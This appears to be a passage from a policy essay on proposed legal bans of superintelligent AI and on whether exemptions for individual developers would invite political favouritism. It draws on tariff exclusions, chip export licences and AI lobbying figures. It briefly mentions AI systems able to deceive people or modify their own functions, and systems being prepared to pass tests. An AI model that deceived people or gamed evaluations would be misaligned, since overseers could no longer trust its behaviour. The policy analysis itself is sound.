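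In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Those rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public.

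Roll Call mentions no way to exempt a developer from the permanent ban. The approvals would apply to advanced AI that the ban does not cover. That might include a general system that matched but did not surpass people, unless it had one of the "precursor characteristics" that the bill also prohibits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. The department would write the rules for these approvals, so its leaders could decide how much discretion to give themselves.

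The bill's penalties would make an approval more valuable. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

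A British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is stricter and has no clause for licences or exemptions. Developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, and neither an intention to produce benefits nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The prohibition would also bind the Crown, so the government could not exempt its own projects.

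The *UK ASI Draft Bill* by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The group published its proposed law in September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law.

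Even this draft leaves officials some discretion, because they would decide when to enforce it. The Home Secretary would have to state the grounds for ordering a developer to suspend an activity. An emergency direction would also have to set out the evidence, and renewing it after six months would require a statement to Parliament. But the Home Secretary would not have to explain a decision not to act. A well-connected company could therefore get something close to an exemption if officials did nothing, and researchers would have no application or approval to count.

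### Ending a ban for everyone

A government can also relax a ban for all developers at once, through a class-wide exemption instead of a case-by-case exit. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their treaty's restrictions, including a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and a research field with years of success in solving such problems.

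Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None of them set criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

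Relaxing the rule for everyone would not end the lobbying. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the formal conditions, whether or not they have dealt with the underlying danger. Other groups might try to keep the ban after development had become safe. A fixed end date would also give companies an obvious time to lobby against renewing the ban. But companies would be lobbying over a rule that applied equally to their competitors, so each would gain less than from an exit of its own.

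### How an exit would differ from a tariff exclusion

The China tariff exclusions provide the most detailed evidence on political connections, but exits from a ban on general AI would differ from them in almost every way that affects favouritism.

| | Section 301 exclusion | Exit from a ban on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Thousands of companies, with about 53,000 requests | Probably a few companies |
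| Size of applicants | Small importers to multinationals | Mostly very large |
| Value | About $2 million in saved tariffs per approval by the end of 2020, on GAO's figures | Possibly billions of dollars |
| Secrecy | USTR posted requests and decisions online | Training code and methods would be secret |
| Objectors | Anyone could comment | Rivals and safety groups, with limited access to the facts |
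| Who may use it | Any importer of the product | The approved developer |
| Reversibility | USTR could let it expire | Difficult once someone has copied the trained system |

The second column describes what seems likely, since no government has run such a programme. The value of an exit is particularly uncertain. If general AI proved as useful as its developers hope, the only company allowed to build it could have an enormous advantage. Companies would then have reason to spend far more on winning an exit than any importer spent on a tariff exclusion.

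If nearly every applicant were a very large company, size would explain little about which ones won exemptions. Nearly all of them would have lobbyists too, so the important differences might be which party their executives supported or which officials they had hired. Given the findings on tariff exclusions, it would be reasonable to look for a partisan pattern.

Political favoritism would also be very difficult to prove. Suppose five companies apply, three of them support the president's party, and officials grant three exits. If officials chose at random, the three supporters would get all three exits one time in ten, so even that result would not be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. Researchers would have to rely more on documents and testimony about each decision.

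Small developers might not apply at all. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, they could train small systems without permission, but a medium-sized project would have to host inspectors from two governments. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some compliance costs would be about the same for a university laboratory as for a giant company. If only the largest companies could afford to comply, they would receive all the exemptions even if officials approved every application.

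Rivals would have the expertise and the motive to object to an exit. But a rival that wanted its own exit might keep quiet for fear of retaliation, a problem that Ludema and colleagues allowed for in their study of tariff suspensions. The people who would suffer most from a dangerous system might not know that a company had applied.

Wrongly approving an exit would also be harder to correct than wrongly refusing one, and the difference would be greater than with tariffs. A developer who was wrongly refused could apply again with better evidence, but withdrawing a permission granted by mistake might not remove the danger. ControlAI's draft would have courts order the destruction of illegally developed models and all their copies, but the authorities could destroy only the copies they had found.

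### Licences for exporting AI chips

US export controls are the closest existing example of official discretion over AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handled the steel and aluminium exclusions, decides whether companies may export advanced chips to countries such as China. Like exits from a ban, these licences involve a possible security risk, a few very large applicants and a product that officials cannot easily get back.

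In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion because it could no longer sell stock it had made or ordered for that market. In July, the company said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. He said he had first asked for 20%.

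In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. In January 2026, the Bureau replaced its presumption of refusal for chips of that class with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show, among other things, that US customers would still have enough chips, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States.

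These terms are public, but the motives for them are disputed. Administration officials argued that selling China some chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia had made the same argument, so it may have persuaded them, which would fit the information channel. Critics suspected that access to the president mattered more. In April 2025, news reports linked an apparent decision not to restrict the H20 to a dinner that Nvidia's chief executive had attended at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. But the government imposed the licence requirement within days of those reports, so the dinner cannot have won Nvidia a lasting exemption.

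The revenue share is better evidence that something other than security affected the decisions, because a chip is equally useful to a foreign army whether or not its maker pays the US government 15% of the revenue. The money was meant for the government, not for anyone's campaign, so this was not the quid pro quo that Grossman and Helpman modelled, but it still gave officials a financial reason to approve exports. If a government took a share of the revenue from systems built under an exit, it would have a similar reason to accept weak evidence of safety.

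The Bureau keeps licence applications confidential under US law, so outsiders can learn the terms that companies or politicians announce but cannot compare approved and refused applications, as researchers did for tariffs. An exit programme would probably have the same problem, because applications would describe technology that both companies and governments wanted to protect.

### What AI companies spend on politics

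AI companies already have the kinds of political connections that the tariff studies measured. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both develop general-purpose AI systems, each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $26 million.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give to candidates directly), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the spending on the 2026 congressional elections.

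A study that counted only donations from company PACs, as the main tariff study did, would miss nearly all of this money. A fuller study would need to include super PACs, executives and investors, and record what each donor wanted. Leading the Future opposes strict state rules on AI, while Public First Action supports stronger ones, so each is partly trying to offset the other's influence. In Grossman and Helpman's model, this competition can protect the public when lobbies are bidding over a general rule. It would be less likely to do so when a company seeks an exit, because the applicant would gain a lot and its opponents might not know what it had offered.

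If a ban came into force, officials would be judging applications from companies and investors who had already spent heavily for or against the politicians in charge. This spending does not show that a company would receive special treatment.

### Why a small bias could matter

Favouritism could affect safety even if it rarely changed a decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose officials receive 100 applications for exits, 20 for safe projects and 80 for unsafe ones. They approve 60% of the safe projects and 2% of the unsafe ones, so on average they grant 12 safe exits and 1.6 unsafe ones.

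Suppose that half of each group has political connections, and that a connection adds 4 percentage points to the chance of approval. Officials then approve 64% of connected safe projects and 6% of connected unsafe ones. On average, safe exits rise only from 12 to 12.4, but unsafe exits double from 1.6 to 3.2.

The 4 points are close to the 3.94 points that Fotak and colleagues associated with a large increase in donations to Republicans. That figure comes from tariffs and is used here as an illustration, not a forecast for AI. The example assumes that connections raise every application's chance by the same number of points. Under Fotak and colleagues' probit model, connections would instead raise an unsafe project's chance from 2% to about 4.2% and a safe project's from 60% to about 72%.

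| Assumption | Safe exits | Unsafe exits | Unsafe share of exits | Chance of at least one unsafe exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections do not matter | 12.0 | 1.6 | 12% | 80% |
| Connections add 4 points | 12.4 | 3.2 | 21% | 96% |
| Connections have the effect in the probit model | 13.2 | 2.5 | 16% | 92% |

The last column assumes that officials make each mistake independently. The increase in unsafe exits depends on how many applications are unsafe and how rarely officials approve them. In the version with a 4-point advantage, the average number of unsafe exits is

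U × (q + s × d)

where U is the number of unsafe applications, q is the chance that officials approve one without connections, s is the share with connections and d is the advantage that connections give. With U = 80, q = 0.02, s = 0.5 and d = 0.04, this comes to 3.2. If officials were worse at their job and approved 10% of unsafe projects, the same favouritism would raise unsafe exits only from 8 to 9.6. Favouritism therefore makes the largest relative difference when officials are otherwise careful.

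But ordinary mistakes are a serious problem even without favouritism. In the first row, officials ignore connections and refuse 98% of unsafe projects, yet they still have an 80% chance of approving at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to approve no more than about one in 1,560 unsafe projects. If one unsafe project could cause a catastrophe, preventing political favouritism would not be enough to make exits safe.

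A ban with no exits would prevent all these unsafe approvals, but it would also stop the 20 safe projects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the safe projects would achieve and how bad the worst outcome could be. The example also assumes a fixed number of applications, but unsafe developers might apply more often if they expected their connections to help, which would make the results worse.

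### The case for allowing exits

Developers usually know more than officials about what they are building. If they can apply for permission, they have a reason to share that knowledge, especially if officials refuse applicants who disclose too little. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, for instance, inspectors could refuse a medium-sized training run if they did not get enough access to its data. A flat ban would give developers less reason to volunteer what they know.

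A general rule will also cover some projects that pose little danger. Scher and colleagues set their limit on computation because officials can measure it, but computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do. A medical system might need a large training run and still be unable to do anything outside medicine. Carveouts would let officials allow such systems without raising the limit for everybody.

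Exceptions might also make a strict ban easier to pass and maintain, as they do for tariffs in Chor, Grant and Li's model. Finke similarly argues that countries are more likely to join an agreement, and less likely to break it, if they have some acceptable way out. A legislature might accept a ban only if it had an exception for cancer research.

This last argument works best for exceptions that have little to do with the ban's purpose. For example, letting a hospital train a narrow system could win support for a ban on general AI with little loss of safety. The most powerful company might also support the ban if it were allowed to build general AI itself, but that exception would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

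### The case against exits

Scher and colleagues admit that they would prefer to limit AI by its capabilities instead of by computation, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained, so they do not propose it. This uncertainty also weakens the argument that developers could give officials the information they need. Unlike an importer, which knows whether it can buy a part outside China, an AI developer may not know whether its next system will be dangerous, and so may be unable to tell officials.

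Officials who lack a reliable test must rely on other signs, such as a company's reputation, the quality of its application or the opinions of people they trust. Those signs favour companies with money and contacts, even when officials try to be fair. When the Commerce Department considered exemptions from steel tariffs, it could at least ask whether a US mill made that type of steel, but nobody yet has an equally clear question to ask about the safety of general AI.

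Experience would not improve officials' judgement much either, since they could mistake a lucky run without accidents for evidence that they had chosen well.

If the law allows no exemptions, a company has nothing to gain by asking for one. It can still lobby to change definitions, weaken enforcement or repeal the ban, but these efforts are more visible than a request for an exemption and often help its competitors too. Some developers might support enforcement if they knew no rival could get an exemption.

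A ban without exits could delay valuable research, and it might collapse if people thought it was unreasonable. It would also move some discretion to places where it is harder to see, as the enforcement powers in the British draft suggest. But on the available evidence, the case against exits is stronger for general AI than for narrow systems, because officials have no reliable way to recognise a safe general system and may not be able to undo a mistake.

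### Which safeguards would help

Independent inspection would most directly address the shortage of reliable information. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could test a company's AI system without letting the company watch or keep detailed results, making it harder to prepare the system for the test. An exit programme could use the same method. But inspectors can't test a system until a developer has at least partly trained it. Scher and colleagues' treaty partly addresses this by letting the technical body examine a system during training and order a pause.

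The evidence that outside checks reduce favouritism is encouraging but limited. Brazil's random audits reduced later corruption only modestly, and AI inspectors would have a harder task because they would be judging a danger that had not yet happened. Their findings would also have to limit what a minister could approve, since otherwise a well-connected company whose project failed inspection could still get it approved just by persuading the minister.

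Officials should have to give written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, which USTR did not do. A dangerous approval is worse than a wrongful refusal, so an exit programme would need to explain approvals most fully, especially when a senior official had overruled the inspectors. No study in this field has tested whether written reasons reduce favouritism, but auditors and courts need them to check a decision.

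Secrecy would limit how much of this officials could publish. ControlAI's draft offers a partial solution for AI emergency plans: the Home Secretary would have to give the full plans to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament and publish only a summary. A similar committee could read the complete file for each exit, although its members might belong to the same party as the minister who approved the exit.

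Logs of contacts between officials and companies would help investigators see who had tried to influence a decision. A log would have made it easier to discover Commerce officials' undocumented discussions of steel and aluminium exclusions. But officials could leave out conversations they wanted to hide, and a company could use an investor or a legislator as a go-between. A log would need to cover meetings with ministers and their advisers, as well as with the staff who handled the application, and there would need to be penalties for omissions.

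Disclosure alone may not prevent favouritism. Fotak and colleagues' stock-price test is weak, but if they interpret it correctly, investors could see the favouritism over tariffs and it continued anyway. Disclosure can work only if someone has both the power and a reason to overturn a bad decision.

Outside objectors could provide that reason. The steel exclusions and tariff suspensions suggest that officials respond to objections, but those objectors were mostly companies protecting their own sales. In an exit programme, the largest developers could use objections to keep out smaller competitors. A public body with its own technical staff, access to secret files and no commercial interest in the result would be a safer objector. It would also need the right to challenge approvals in court. Appeal rights usually protect only the applicant, as in the SANDBOX Act's plan for AI waivers, and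 an applicant has no reason to contest its own approval.

Class-wide permits reduce the reward for political connections the most, and they also help firms that cannot afford to apply. A ban on general AI could include such permits for narrow medical or driving systems, like Commerce's general exclusions for some steel and aluminium products. Officials would have to describe the permitted activity broadly enough to cover every comparable developer, or the permit might fit only one company's product.

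For general AI, the same openness would increase the danger. If officials approved an unsafe project by mistake, a firm-specific exit would allow one such system, while a class-wide permit could allow dozens. Officials might reasonably demand much stronger evidence before granting a permit that everyone could use. A project that could not meet that standard would then need a firm-specific exit, where political connections help the most.
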